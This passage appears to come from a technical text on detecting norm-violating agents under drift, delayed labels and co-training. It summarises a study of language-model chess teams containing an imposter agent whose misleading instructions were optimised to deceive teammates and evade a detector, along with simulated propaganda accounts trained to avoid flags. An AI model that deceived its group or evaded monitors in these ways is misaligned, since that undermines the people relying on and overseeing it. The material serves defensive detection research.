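The usual remedy is to reweight the examples so that the two classes count equally, as Vinitsky and colleagues did. With ten defectors among 500 histories, each defector counts 49 times as much as each non-defector. This increases the penalty for missing a defector, but it adds no information. If all ten defectors strip patches in the same way, the training data still contain only one way of stripping patches. Reweighting also makes the results noisier. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. Here it is about 39, so an average over the 500 weighted histories is roughly as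 precise as one over 39 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting also inflates the detector's probabilities. Suppose a detector trained on balanced classes gives an agent a 90% chance of being a defector, which is odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 2%, the correct odds are 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, or a probability of 15.5%. A designer who knows the base rate can make this correction, but the base rate changes as the agents learn, and estimating it also requires labels.

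Successful deterrence makes the shortage worse because it lowers the base rate of defection. A set of 500 histories would contain 100 defectors at a base rate of 20%, but fewer as the rate falls. If defection stops altogether, the detector may lose its ability to recognise it, as may have happened in Clean Up.

A designer can save the histories of past defectors and mix them into later training, which is called replay. Whether this helps depends on how much defectors have changed since. In the harvest example, suppose the designer has ten current defectors and 90 saved ones, and wants to estimate the average harvest of current defectors. If harvests have a standard deviation of 1 apple per 100 steps, the ten current defectors alone give a typical error of 0.32. Pooling all 100 cuts the error to 0.21 if the average has moved by 0.2 since the designer saved the others, but raises it to 0.91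 if the average has moved by 1. Pooling reduces the error only when the average has moved by less than a third of an apple. Saved histories are also useful if defectors later return to an old strategy, which is a particular risk when the detector and the policies take turns training.

### Labels that arrive late

Finding out whether an agent broke a norm may take a while. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports delays of several days for most card payments, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. In the apple game, an inspector who could only examine recordings after an episode would produce labels at the speed the recordings play.

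Whether late labels are still useful depends on how long the delay is compared with the speed of drift. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), which studies rare classes in drifting data, divides the delay by the time the new pattern takes to replace the old one. It treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe, because the label arrives before the new pattern has taken over. At a ratio of 1, the labels describe a mixture of old and new, and at 2 they describe a pattern that no longer exists. In the runs by Perolat and colleagues, agents learned to remove rivals about 600 episodes after the first phase ended. On that scale, a delay of 150 episodes would be safe and one of 1,200 would not, though the three ratios are test settings and not sharp limits.

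Delayed labels also make drift harder to notice. Most drift alarms monitor whether each prediction was right, as *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) explains, so they cannot respond until labels arrive. Until then, a designer could estimate the detector's accuracy from its own probabilities. If it gives 100 agents a 90% chance of being defectors, about 90 of them should be. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that under drift the probabilities no longer match the actual rates, and that the resulting accuracy estimates are usually too optimistic.

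A worse problem arises when the delay depends on the label. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) gives fraud as an example. Fraudulent payments are labelled quickly because someone complains, while most genuine payments are labelled genuine only after a fixed period without a complaint.

Suppose the apple game works in the same way. A victim's complaint identifies a defector within ten episodes, and an agent counts as compliant after 100 episodes without a complaint. Each episode yields 100 agent histories, two of them from defectors. A designer who trains on the last 120 episodes then has labels for the defectors from 110 episodes but for the compliant agents from only 20. The labelled histories come from 220 defectors and 1,960 compliant agents, so defectors appear to be about 10% of the population instead of 2%.

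All the compliant examples are also at least 100 episodes old, while many of the defectors are recent. If every agent has become better at harvesting, the detector can separate the classes partly by skill, and will then flag honest agents because they have improved. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late labels bias an estimate if either the delay or the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the label; otherwise, they only make the estimate out of date.

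The designer can remove this bias by ignoring each defector's label until the compliant labels from the same episode arrive. Both classes then cover the same period, but every example is at least 100 episodes old.

### Labels only where someone looks

If inspectors check only the agents that the detector flags, the designer learns how many flags were right but not how many defectors the detector missed. This is the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes it as a difference in the distribution of features and true labels between the cases with a known label and the whole population. The detector trains on the labeled cases but has to work on the whole population.

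Sanctions can also hide labels. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that automatically blocking suspected fraud prevents the complaint that would have confirmed it. Likewise, if the group expels a flagged agent without an inspection, nobody finds out whether the agent would have stripped a patch, so a false alarm never becomes a training example labelled "compliant".

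*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how such data can mislead a model permanently. Each day, the paper's model sends one officer to one of two areas, with probabilities proportional to the incidents on record in each. The officer can record an incident only in the area visited, and each recorded incident makes another visit there more likely. If the true rates are 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends the officer to the second area with probability 1. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the initial records.

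Reports from residents reduce this effect because they arrive no matter where the officer is. The 10% area should get 48% of visits. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 38% if reports have 10% of the total weight, and 46% if they have half. So giving independent reports even a modest weight removes most of the error in this case. The calculation assumes that residents report at the true rate. Agents in the apple game could also report what they see, but their reports may be as unreliable as the early zaps that Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier learned from.

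Random inspections avoid the loop, but most of them find nothing. In the harvest example with a 2% base rate, about one in every four or five flagged agents (22%) is a defector, compared with only about one in 685 of the agents that the detector clears. These missed defectors are the most useful examples for training the detector, but finding ten of them would take nearly 7,000 inspections of cleared agents.

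The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both random and targeted audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) studied this system with IRS staff in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Each year, the IRS audits about 15,000 tax returns chosen at random within groups defined by income and tax credits. It uses the results to estimate total unpaid tax and to train a model that selects other returns for targeted audits. The results of the targeted audits do not go into the model's training data, so the model's choices do not distort what it learns from. The drawbacks are a small training set and thorough audits of many people who did nothing wrong. Critics object to the burden on those people, and the number of random audits has been falling.

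Henderson and colleagues used data from the random audits of 2006 to 2014 to test ways of using one set of audits both to recover unpaid tax and to estimate underpayment in the whole population. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to remove it.

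Their own method gives that guarantee. It groups returns by predicted risk, draws more often from the riskier groups, and chooses at random within each group. Each return then has a known chance of selection, and the estimate divides each result by that chance. In the apple game, an inspected agent that had a 5% chance of being chosen would count as 20 agents. This corrects for the uneven sampling on average, but the variance is higher because a single unlikely discovery can move the estimate a lot.

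Weighting cannot correct for agents that inspectors would never check. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases that look obvious to the people deciding may never be labeled, so a model can only extrapolate to them. If inspectors always skip agents with small harvests, a defector that strips patches slowly will never be labeled. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* explains that weights based on recorded features also fail if inspectors used unrecorded information to choose whom to check.

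The best share of random inspections depends on how much harm mistakes do while the detector is learning. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) includes that harm in the objective, so an inspection is worthwhile only if it improves later decisions enough to make up for the immediate loss. When agents keep learning, each inspection also becomes less useful over time, so the designer can never stop exploring.

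### How far back to train

Since old labels describe old behaviour, the designer has to decide how many of them to use. Let W be the number of most recent labelled examples in the training set. The error from having a limited sample falls roughly as 1/√W. Let Δ be the most that the distribution of examples can change from one to the next, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. An example that is W steps old can then differ from current behaviour by up to ΔW. Setting the constants to 1, the total error is at most about

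E(W) = 1/√W + ΔW

The derivative is −½W^(−3/2) + Δ. Setting it to zero gives the best window:

W* = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3)

This is about 63 examples for Δ = 0.001, with an error of 0.19, and about 292 examples for Δ = 0.0001, with an error of 0.088. The table shows the results for other windows.

| Window | Error when Δ = 0.001 | Error when Δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 63 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
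| 292 | 0.35 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 0.13 |

If drift is ten times slower, the window can be more than four times as long, but the error falls only by roughly half. When drift is fast, a window that is too long adds more error than one that is too short.

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives the general form of this result, which other researchers worked out in the 1990s. The sampling error is of order √(ν/W), where ν is the VC dimension of the family of possible detectors. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is, and equals the largest number of examples that its detectors can label in every possible way. The best window is then of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) and the error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), which no method can improve on in the worst case. With the same constants as before, a detector with eight times the VC dimension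 needs twice the window and ends up with twice the error, so simple detectors have an advantage when drift is fast.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much a shortage of labels raises the error. Suppose the designer needs examples of defectors, and their behaviour drifts by at most 0.0001 per agent history. If 2% of histories come from defectors, a defector appears once every 50 histories on average, so Δ per useful example is 0.005. The best window then contains only about 22 defectors, and the error rises from 0.088 to 0.32. If inspectors identify only one defector in ten, the best window contains about five identified defectors, and the error is 0.70.

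If every label arrives D examples late, the oldest example in the window is W + D steps old, which adds ΔD to the error whatever the window size. With Δ = 0.0001, a delay of 1,000 examples adds 0.1. The best window size stays the same, so a designer cannot make up for late labels by changing it.

All this assumes that the designer knows Δ, which is rarely true. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose the window without knowing it:

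1. Start with the most recent example, so the window *r* is 1.
2. For every detector in the family, compare its error rate on the last *r* examples with its error rate on the last 2*r*, and find the largest difference.
3. If that difference is small enough to be sampling noise, double *r* and repeat. Otherwise, stop and train on the last *r* examples.

If the two error rates agree, the older examples probably still resemble the newer ones, so including them reduces noise and adds little error. The resulting window's error is within a constant factor of the best that the standard bound allows for the actual drift. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies the same idea to estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs. These outcomes could be the actions agents take.

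The guarantee is weak for small samples because the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21. If that error is 1/√W, the guarantee is useful only if the window exceeds 441 examples. Comparing every detector in the family is also impractical when the detectors are neural networks. The theory assumes independent examples, but successive histories of the same agent resemble each other.

A window is also limited when defectors return to a strategy from long ago. The most useful examples are then older than a stretch of irrelevant ones, and any window long enough to include the useful examples also includes the irrelevant ones.

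### Learning how to update

A window of 20 or so defectors is far too small to train a neural network from scratch. But a designer may have plenty of examples of older defectors, whose behaviour changed several times. Meta-learning uses these examples to train a detector that can adapt to a new strategy from a few new examples, so the older defectors are useful even if none of them behaves like the current ones.

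Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, tested this on groups of language models that play chess together. Four agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, play against the chess program Stockfish, set to the strength of a strong national-level player. On each turn, Stockfish also suggests up to four moves of different quality to the agents, without indicating which are better. Each agent first analyses one of the moves. Then all the agents read the four analyses, recommend a move, and finally vote.

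In some games, one agent is an imposter that argues for a weak move. Unlike a defector, it follows instructions to mislead the others and gains nothing for itself. An automated search adjusted those instructions over four generations to make the imposters more damaging and harder to detect, producing 240 strategies.

The resulting dataset, GAMBIT, has 37,352 labelled instances, of which 6,623 come from imposters. Each instance contains the four analyses, one agent's recommendation, and a label for whether that agent was the imposter. The labels are certain because the researchers assigned the roles. Generating the data with a single model cost about $1,100.

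The training set had 22,104 instances with 178 strategies from the first two generations, and the test set had 5,700 instances with 62 strategies from the last two. The remaining 9,548 instances came from live games. The strategies changed so much that old labels were nearly useless for training a simple detector. A text classifier had an F1 of at least 0.968 when trained and tested on the same generation, but only 0.017 when trained on the second and tested on the fourth.

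The main detector is a small language model with 3 billion parameters. Its two trainable parts are a set of adapters θ, which are small matrices added to the model's layers, and a classification head *h*, a small network that turns the model's output into a verdict. Training treats each imposter strategy as a separate task, and each step draws four of these tasks.

1. For each strategy, take ten imposter instances and ten honest ones, called the support set.
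2. Calculate how the head would have to change to reduce its error on these 20 examples, and take one small step in that direction: *h*′ = *h* − 0.01 · ∇L(support; θ, *h*), where L is the classification error and ∇ its gradient with respect to *h*. The adapters stay fixed.
3. Test the updated head *h*′ on 60 other instances of the same strategy, ten from imposters and 50 from honest agents.
4. Change the adapters and the original head to reduce the error in step 3, using all four strategies together.

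The method is called ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". Ordinary training would reward the detector for classifying the old strategies correctly, but ANIL rewards it for classifying each strategy correctly after a single update to the head. The adapters therefore learn features that let one step on 20 examples make a large difference. For speed, step 4 approximates the change to the original head by using the change calculated at the updated head.

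When a new strategy appears, the designer carries out only steps 1 and 2, using 20 labelled examples of that strategy, which takes a few seconds. Because the update changes only the head, it is also less able to overfit the 20 examples than an update to the whole network would be.

### What one update gained

Le Mercier and colleagues compared ANIL with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model and with simpler detectors. All got the same one-step update on 20 examples of each new strategy. The second column of the table gives the F1 across the whole test set before any update, and the third gives the average change per strategy.

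| Detector | F1 before the update | Average gain from the update | Strategies improved, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on fixed text features | 0.499 | +0.001 | 1 |
| 1.2-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.508 | 0.000 | 2 |
| 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.612 | +0.025 | 20 |
| 3-billion-parameter model, ANIL | 0.616 | +0.193 | 43 |

The two versions of the larger model were almost equally accurate before the update, so a conventional test would not have shown which one was easier to update. The average F1 per strategy rose from 0.547 to 0.740 with ANIL, and from 0.537 to 0.562 with ordinary fine-tuning. ANIL also needed fewer than half as many training passes.

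The 19 strategies that did not improve all had an F1 above 0.95 already. The largest gains were on strategies that the detector had missed almost entirely. F1 rose from 0 to 0.722 on one of them and from 0.073 to 0.741 on another. But the update barely helped on a third, where F1 rose only from 0.036 to 0.079.

ANIL also trains less reliably. With the 1.2-billion-parameter model, it produced a detector that classified every agent as honest, although ordinary fine-tuning of that model worked. A larger model alone does not prevent this failure, since an 8-billion-parameter model failed in the same way under ordinary fine-tuning.

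Instead of training a detector, one can show labelled examples to a large language model in its prompt. On 960 test cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 7.8% of honest agents with five examples and 6.4% with ten. The ANIL detector flagged no honest agents but missed more imposters. The comparison favours the ANIL detector because 178 of the 240 strategies in those cases came from its training set.

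The gain also depends on the base rate. It was measured with one imposter instance for every five honest ones. With one for every 75, the same update lowered average F1 by 0.134, and only nine strategies improved. Recall rose from 0.478 to 0.693, but precision fell from 0.819 to 0.361. These averages imply that the false-alarm rate rose from roughly 0.1% to 1.6%, enough for false flags to outnumber true ones at this base rate.

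The cause is the balanced support set, which shifts the detector's implicit base rate toward equal numbers of imposters and honest agents. The standard formula for correcting the base rate overcorrected. Precision recovered to 0.746, but recall dropped to 0.300, below its level before the update. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend resetting the threshold after each update, using unlabelled turns from normal play. This could plausibly work when nearly all agents are honest, but they did not test it.

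### The detector in live games

The same study used the ANIL detector in live games against 20 of the most damaging test strategies, but without the 20-example update. These games therefore measure how well the detector works against unfamiliar strategies, not whether updating it helps.

In one version, the agents saw the detector's probability that each teammate was defecting before they voted. In another, the system silently expelled any agent with a probability above 50% for the rest of the game. The table gives scores for the final position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, over 20 games for each condition. Positive scores favour the agents, and the researchers treat a difference of 100 as meaningful.

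| Condition | Imposter | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents, no detector | None | +198 | +271 |
| No detector | New agent each turn | −284.5 | −59 |
| Scores shown to agents | New agent each turn | +30.5 | −28 |
| Flagged agent ignored for that turn | New agent each turn | −171.5 | −21 |
| Current and highest past scores shown | Same agent all game | +46.5 | +158 |
| Flagged agent silently expelled | Same agent all game | +262 | +221 |

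Showing the scores recovered about two thirds of the loss as measured by the median, and expulsion recovered all of it. The means are less clear, and showing the scores improved the mean by only about 30 centipawns.

Expulsion also had an easier test, because the imposter was the same agent all game and one correct flag solved the problem. When past scores were first shown, a different agent could be the imposter on each turn. Compared with the fairer version, which showed past scores and had a fixed imposter, expulsion still did much better by the median, but its lead by the mean was only 64 centipawns. No games were run with a fixed imposter and no detector, so the full benefit of expulsion is unknown.

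Expulsion worked even though the detector flagged imposters on only 34% of their turns when the scores were shown. It raised only one false flag in 796 turns with four honest agents. If each turn gave an independent 34% chance of a flag, an imposter would have a 94% chance of being flagged at least once within seven turns. The study reports that the system expelled the imposter in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average. That percentage is not possible with 20 games, though it would fit eight games out of nine. The system also expelled one honest agent, after the imposter was gone.

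Showing the scores changed how the honest agents reasoned. When all four were honest, nearly every score was 0%, but the median still fell from +198 to +93. Some agents took a teammate's low probability of being an imposter as evidence that the teammate was good at chess. Agents that had disagreed with the majority adopted its view in 77% of cases, compared with 37% without the scores.

A plain warning that one agent might be an imposter also did harm when there was none, lowering the median to +46.5. When there was one, the warning raised the median to +145, a better result than showing the scores produced. Judging by the means, a warning would be worthwhile if more than about 27% of games had an imposter. This figure is rough, partly because the imposters in the warned and unwarned groups received their moves under different rules. Having Gemini 3.1 Pro judge complete discussions from outside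 the group worked less well, missing 61% of imposters.

### Where the next ten defectors come from

The study covers one model, one task and groups of four with at most one imposter. The honest agents did not learn from game to game, so only the imposters caused drift. In the apple game, compliant agents would change too, so the ten honest examples in each support set would go out of date along with the ten defector examples.

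The main practical obstacle is getting enough labels. Honest examples are easy to find when most agents are honest, but someone has to identify ten instances of each new kind of defection. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that people review the detector's flags, which they would probably do anyway before removing an agent. If a reviewer confirmed that an expelled agent was an imposter, its earlier turns could be labeled too, and at seven turns per game, two games would provide the ten examples.

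But reviewing flags yields labels only if the detector raises flags, and the update helps most with strategies that the detector does not recognise. An F1 of 0 means that it caught no imposters, so for the strategy that improved from 0 to 0.722, reviewing flags would have produced none of the ten examples. The researchers acknowledge that labels would then have to come from another signal, such as a lost game or a user's complaint, but they did not simulate collecting them. In the apple game, that signal might be a bare patch, but an inspector would still have to work out who stripped it, and do so ten times before the defectors changed their strategy again.

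## Training the detector and the policies in turn

In a simulation, the agents can keep learning against the current detector while the simulator labels what they do, so the designer does not have to wait for defectors to change and then search for ten examples of the new kind. The detector then trains on the labeled histories, and the agents and the detector continue to take turns. This procedure, known as co-training, deliberately runs the retraining cycle that ended badly in the harvest example, but in a simulation, where a bad outcome harms nobody.

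### The loop

1. Train the detector on episodes from the starting policies, without changing the policies. This is the warm-up.
2. Run new episodes with the current policies, and label each agent's history from the simulator's count of violations.
3. Update the policies on these episodes. The detector's verdicts affect the agents' rewards, but the detector does not change.
4. Update the detector on labelled histories from this round and some from earlier rounds, without changing the policies.
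5. Save a copy of the detector, the policies and the histories.
6. Return to step 2, until the results meet a stopping rule.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) uses this kind of loop to train detectors of social media accounts that states secretly run for propaganda.

Each side learns more easily while the other is held fixed. The agents face the same detector throughout step 3, and the detector learns from an unchanging dataset in step 4. But a permanently frozen detector, like Tang and colleagues' network, can go out of date. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) gives this reason for training a robot that explores objects together with the network that identifies them.

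Without the warm-up, a new detector would flag agents more or less at random, and the agents would learn nothing about the norm from the first sanctions.

### How much to train each side

If the detector gets too few updates, it falls behind the policies. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that updating a discriminator (a network that separates a model's output from an expert's) only once per policy step under-trains it, so the model learns from a noisy signal that it can exploit. The paper's remedies include updating the discriminator several times per policy step and limiting the size of the reward.

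Too many discriminator updates can also stop the policy from improving. *TAD* (2026), which trains a student policy to imitate a teacher, tried 100 discriminator updates per step. The discriminator's accuracy approached 0.998 within a few steps, but the student did not improve. Weaker discriminator training did not raise the student's success either, and the versions differed in several settings, so the update ratio was probably not the only problem.

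A very accurate detector can fail to change behaviour, as the harvest example shows. With a threshold of 3.5 apples per 100 steps, a defector that averages 5 is flagged 93.3% of the time. Harvesting 0.1 apples less lowers the flag rate by 1.4 percentage points, so this small change benefits the defector only if the fine is worth more than about 7 apples per 100 steps. If the detector averages four independent stretches, the standard deviation halves and the detector flags the defector 99.9% of the time. The same small change then benefits the defector only if the fine exceeds about 80 apples. Complying outright would benefit it with a fine of about 3, but an agent that learns by small steps may never discover this.

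If the detector is too strong, it flags nearly every defector while the policies hardly change. If it is too weak, its accuracy on new episodes stays near chance while defectors' rewards rise.

Tian and Rizoiu give both sides the same number of updates after the warm-up. For image generators and similar models, *Deciding When to Switch* (2026) replaces the fixed ratio with a statistical test. The discriminator's turn ends when there is enough evidence that it can separate real samples from generated ones, or when it reaches a maximum number of updates. A designer could similarly end a detector's turn when there is enough evidence that it can separate defecting histories from compliant ones.

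A co-trained detector can also end up judging every agent the same way. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a language model's answers and a verifier that judges them improve together. With an existing training method, the verifier came to reject every answer. Using a different learning algorithm and training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers prevented this. For a detector, the warning sign would be a false-alarm rate close to 100% if it flags everyone, or a miss rate close to 100% if it clears everyone. Training it on balanced data would again require the base-rate correction described earlier.

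The choice of features also matters, because simulated defectors may share habits unrelated to defecting. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) co-trains a language model with a discriminator that recognises human writing. The discriminator receives selected features because with raw text it could rely on superficial differences such as formatting. In the apple game, a detector that saw every movement might learn to recognise the simulated defectors by how they turn corners.

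### Which opponents to train against

Suppose defectors can strip patches either early or late in an episode. At first they all do it early, and the detector learns to catch them. They switch to stripping late, and the detector retrains on the new histories alone. It may then stop recognizing early stripping, so the defectors switch back. The detector looks accurate after every update, but the cycle can continue indefinitely.

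*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) found such cycles in a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors when agents trained only against the latest version of themselves. Agents that trained against versions from their whole history seemed less affected.

When a detector has this problem, its accuracy on new episodes, measured just before each update, drops at intervals. When tested on defectors from earlier rounds, it also misses some that it used to catch. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the first of these measurements over 748 updates. A discriminator that kept old examples in its training data had slightly higher and steadier accuracy than one that did not, and its accuracy fell below chance less often. These figures come from one run, and the model the discriminator judged was also changing, so they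 do not prove that the stored examples caused the difference.

The best share of old opponents in training varies even between similar tasks. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated sumo wrestlers against past versions of themselves, then held matches between wrestlers that had trained with different ranges of opponents. The table shows average win rates for a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged "ant".

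| Opponents used in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Versions from the last fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Versions from the last half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent was the worst choice for both the ant and the humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the earliest humanoids were poor opponents because they could not stand up, whereas even an untrained ant is hard to push out of a small ring. Similarly, defectors from the first rounds are worth keeping only if their behaviour could still fool a detector.

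Playing old opponents also uses up training time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) trained agents on a four-player card game with a small training budget. In one run of each method, agents trained against their current policy won 43.5% of games against a rule-based opponent, and agents trained against saved versions won 40.6%. *Syllabus* (2024) found no difference between three ways of choosing opponents in a laser-tag game. However, both studies tested their agents against fixed opponents, which cannot learn to exploit what an agent has forgotten.

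A reasonable schedule is to begin with mostly recent opponents and add older ones when progress slows. *ShuttleArena* (2026) added older opponents in a badminton simulation after training on recent ones levelled off at about 3 million steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead played a fixed 20% of games against past versions.

If a fixed share of training is spread evenly over old rounds, each round gets less as the history grows. For example, 20% of training spread over 100 rounds gives each only 0.2%. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes prioritised fictitious self-play, which addresses this by choosing harder opponents more often. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each opponent by (1 − *x*)², where *x* measures how well the learner does against it.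 If a detector flags three stored defectors 95%, 70% and 40% of the time, they get under 1%, about 20% and about 80% of the training respectively.

This method needs reliable labels. A policy that has stopped stripping patches is also hard to flag, so if it were still labelled "defector", the detector would spend most of its training on a compliant agent. The designer should recheck the label of every stored policy against the simulator's count of violations.

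Replaying old histories causes another problem when compliant agents are learning too. In the harvest example, if the average harvests of compliant agents and defectors both rise by 1, a detector trained equally on old and new histories sets its threshold at 4. It then flags 15.9% of compliant agents, compared with 6.7% if it were trained only on new histories. Measuring each harvest relative to the average across all agents in that round would prevent this increase if the share of defectors stayed the same.

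Training only on the newest opponent can still produce a good result if the designer saves every version. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained wind-farm controllers against an adversary that falsified their sensor readings. They compared training against the newest adversary, training against a pool of all past ones, and training both sides at once. The first method produced the best controller. In its worst case, that controller produced 8% more power than a standard controller, while others lost 32% and 39%.

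That method also caused forgetting, and two of its controllers could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise or with accurate readings. Quick and colleagues avoided those controllers by testing every version against all the adversaries from the same method and choosing the best. The simulation had only two turbines and five test conditions, but the result suggests that designers should not automatically use the last detector from a run.

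### Limiting how fast the policies change

The more the policies change between detector updates, the less the detector's training data resemble what it sees next. Many of these studies use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that discourages large changes. With a common setting, it gives no incentive to change an action's probability by more than a fifth in one update. Small changes can still accumulate. If the chance of taking a last apple rose by a fifth at every update, it would go from 5% to 31% in ten updates, turning a compliant agent into the kind of defector that the sequential test was designed to catch.

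A stronger constraint penalises distance from the starting policy. Tian and Rizoiu apply this penalty in the games where agents start as copies of real accounts. With it, the agents escaped detection 5 to 8 percentage points less often but were more realistic. Their similarity to the original accounts was 0.71 with the penalty and 0.42 without it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

If the constraint is too loose, the detector's accuracy drops sharply between updates. If it is too tight, the policies soon stop changing, and the detector looks excellent until it is tested on an agent that trained without the constraint. Designers can also impose the constraint only in simulation, so agents that belong to other people may learn faster than it allows.

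### Deciding when to stop

Tian and Rizoiu stop a game when both sides' average rewards and the detector's miss rate are stable over two consecutive windows of rounds, or when the game reaches a maximum length. They keep the last few versions of each side and choose one at random for each episode, which makes the result depend less on where in a cycle training stopped.

Averages can hide a cycle, however. If the miss rate alternates between 10% and 50%, the average over any even number of rounds is 30%, so training appears to have settled. The designer should also look at the worst round in each window.

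Some games never settle, and Quick and colleagues think this is likely for all three of their methods. When one method did level off, the adversary was winning. Training for longer can also make an agent worse against new opponents. Bansal and colleagues found that agents came to rely on the habits of one opponent. They also found that training three policies together reduced this problem for the humanoid wrestlers but made little difference for the ants.

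Low accuracy is not always a reason to continue. As Damani and colleagues explain, the best possible discriminator gives a sample the probability

D(*z*) = ρ(*z*) / [ρ(*z*) + π(*z*)]

where ρ(*z*) is the probability of features *z* in the human examples and π(*z*) is their probability under the policy. If the two are equal, D is always 0.5. A detector would likewise do no better than chance if every former defector now behaved just like a compliant agent. When accuracy falls to chance, the designer should check the simulator's count of violations. If there are few, co-training has succeeded. If there are many, the detector needs better features.

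### Ten games against simulated propaganda accounts

Tian and Rizoiu trained their detectors on 12 propaganda campaigns that Twitter had exposed, and held out eight others for testing. For comparison, they used real accounts outside these campaigns that had posted about similar topics at a similar rate. The simulated accounts choose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a language model writes the text.

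The detector reads an account's posts one at a time and decides whether to wait, flag the account or clear it. It earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a false alarm, 2 for a miss and a small amount each time it waits. If no more posts were coming, it would maximize its expected reward by flagging any account with more than a 40% chance of belonging to a campaign.

Nine of the ten games combine three starting policies with three objectives. The agent starts as a copy of real campaign accounts, with no further training, further training to attract engagement, or further training against a fixed detector. It then earns reward for avoiding a flag, for attracting engagement, or for both. In the tenth game, the agent remains a fixed copy of real accounts.

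In each game, the detector starts with random weights and has a warm-up. The detector and the policies then take turns training. With a set probability, which the paper doesn't give, each trains on material from a random earlier round instead of the current one. A stored history would be little use if it ended where an older detector had made its decision, so the simulation always generates the whole history. In the apple game, the equivalent would be to let flagged agents keep playing in some of the training episodes.

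After the ten games, Tian and Rizoiu tested every agent against every detector, a procedure called cross-play. They ranked the agents by average miss rate and trained a new detector on them, starting with the easiest to detect. They added the next-easiest agent when the detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate were low enough, or after a maximum number of updates. Earlier agents stayed in the pool, and the detector trained most often on those it was currently missing most.

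This detector missed 15% of the adaptive agents' accounts, while a static detector trained only on the archived campaigns missed 43%. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 10% and 12%. The table shows macro F1 on test sets with equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts. A detector that labeled every account ordinary would score 0.33.

| Detector's training | Unseen actors | Agents that began as copies | Agents first trained for engagement | Agents first trained against a detector |
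|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Co-trained with copies | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Co-trained with engagement-trained agents | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Co-trained with detector-trained agents | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All ten agents, hard to easy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| All ten agents, random order | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
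| All ten agents, easy to hard | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Training a detector alongside one kind of agent helped mainly against that kind. The detector that trained with copies scored 0.75 against them, but only 0.31 against agents that had first trained against a detector, which is no better than the score from clearing every agent.

Most of the improvement comes from training on a mixture of opponents. Training on all ten agents in random order reduced the miss rate from 43% to 22%, and the easy-to-hard order reduced it by another 7 points. The hard-to-easy order did worse than random order on every test in the table. An untrained detector may learn little from agents it cannot catch, or it may forget the hard agents while it trains on the easy ones. These results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

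The advantage on unseen actors is smaller over the best existing detector, IOHunter, which also uses connections between accounts. IOHunter scored 0.79 without any co-training, and the difference from 0.81 is smaller than the variation between runs. Against adaptive agents, IOHunter did much worse than the easy-to-hard detector, scoring between 0.60 and 0.79.

The miss rates are also inconsistent with the F1 scores. A miss rate of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 12% would give a macro F1 of about 0.72 on a balanced test set, but the static detector scored between 0.28 and 0.65 against the adaptive agents. The two sets of figures probably come from different test conditions, so it is safer to compare detectors within each set.

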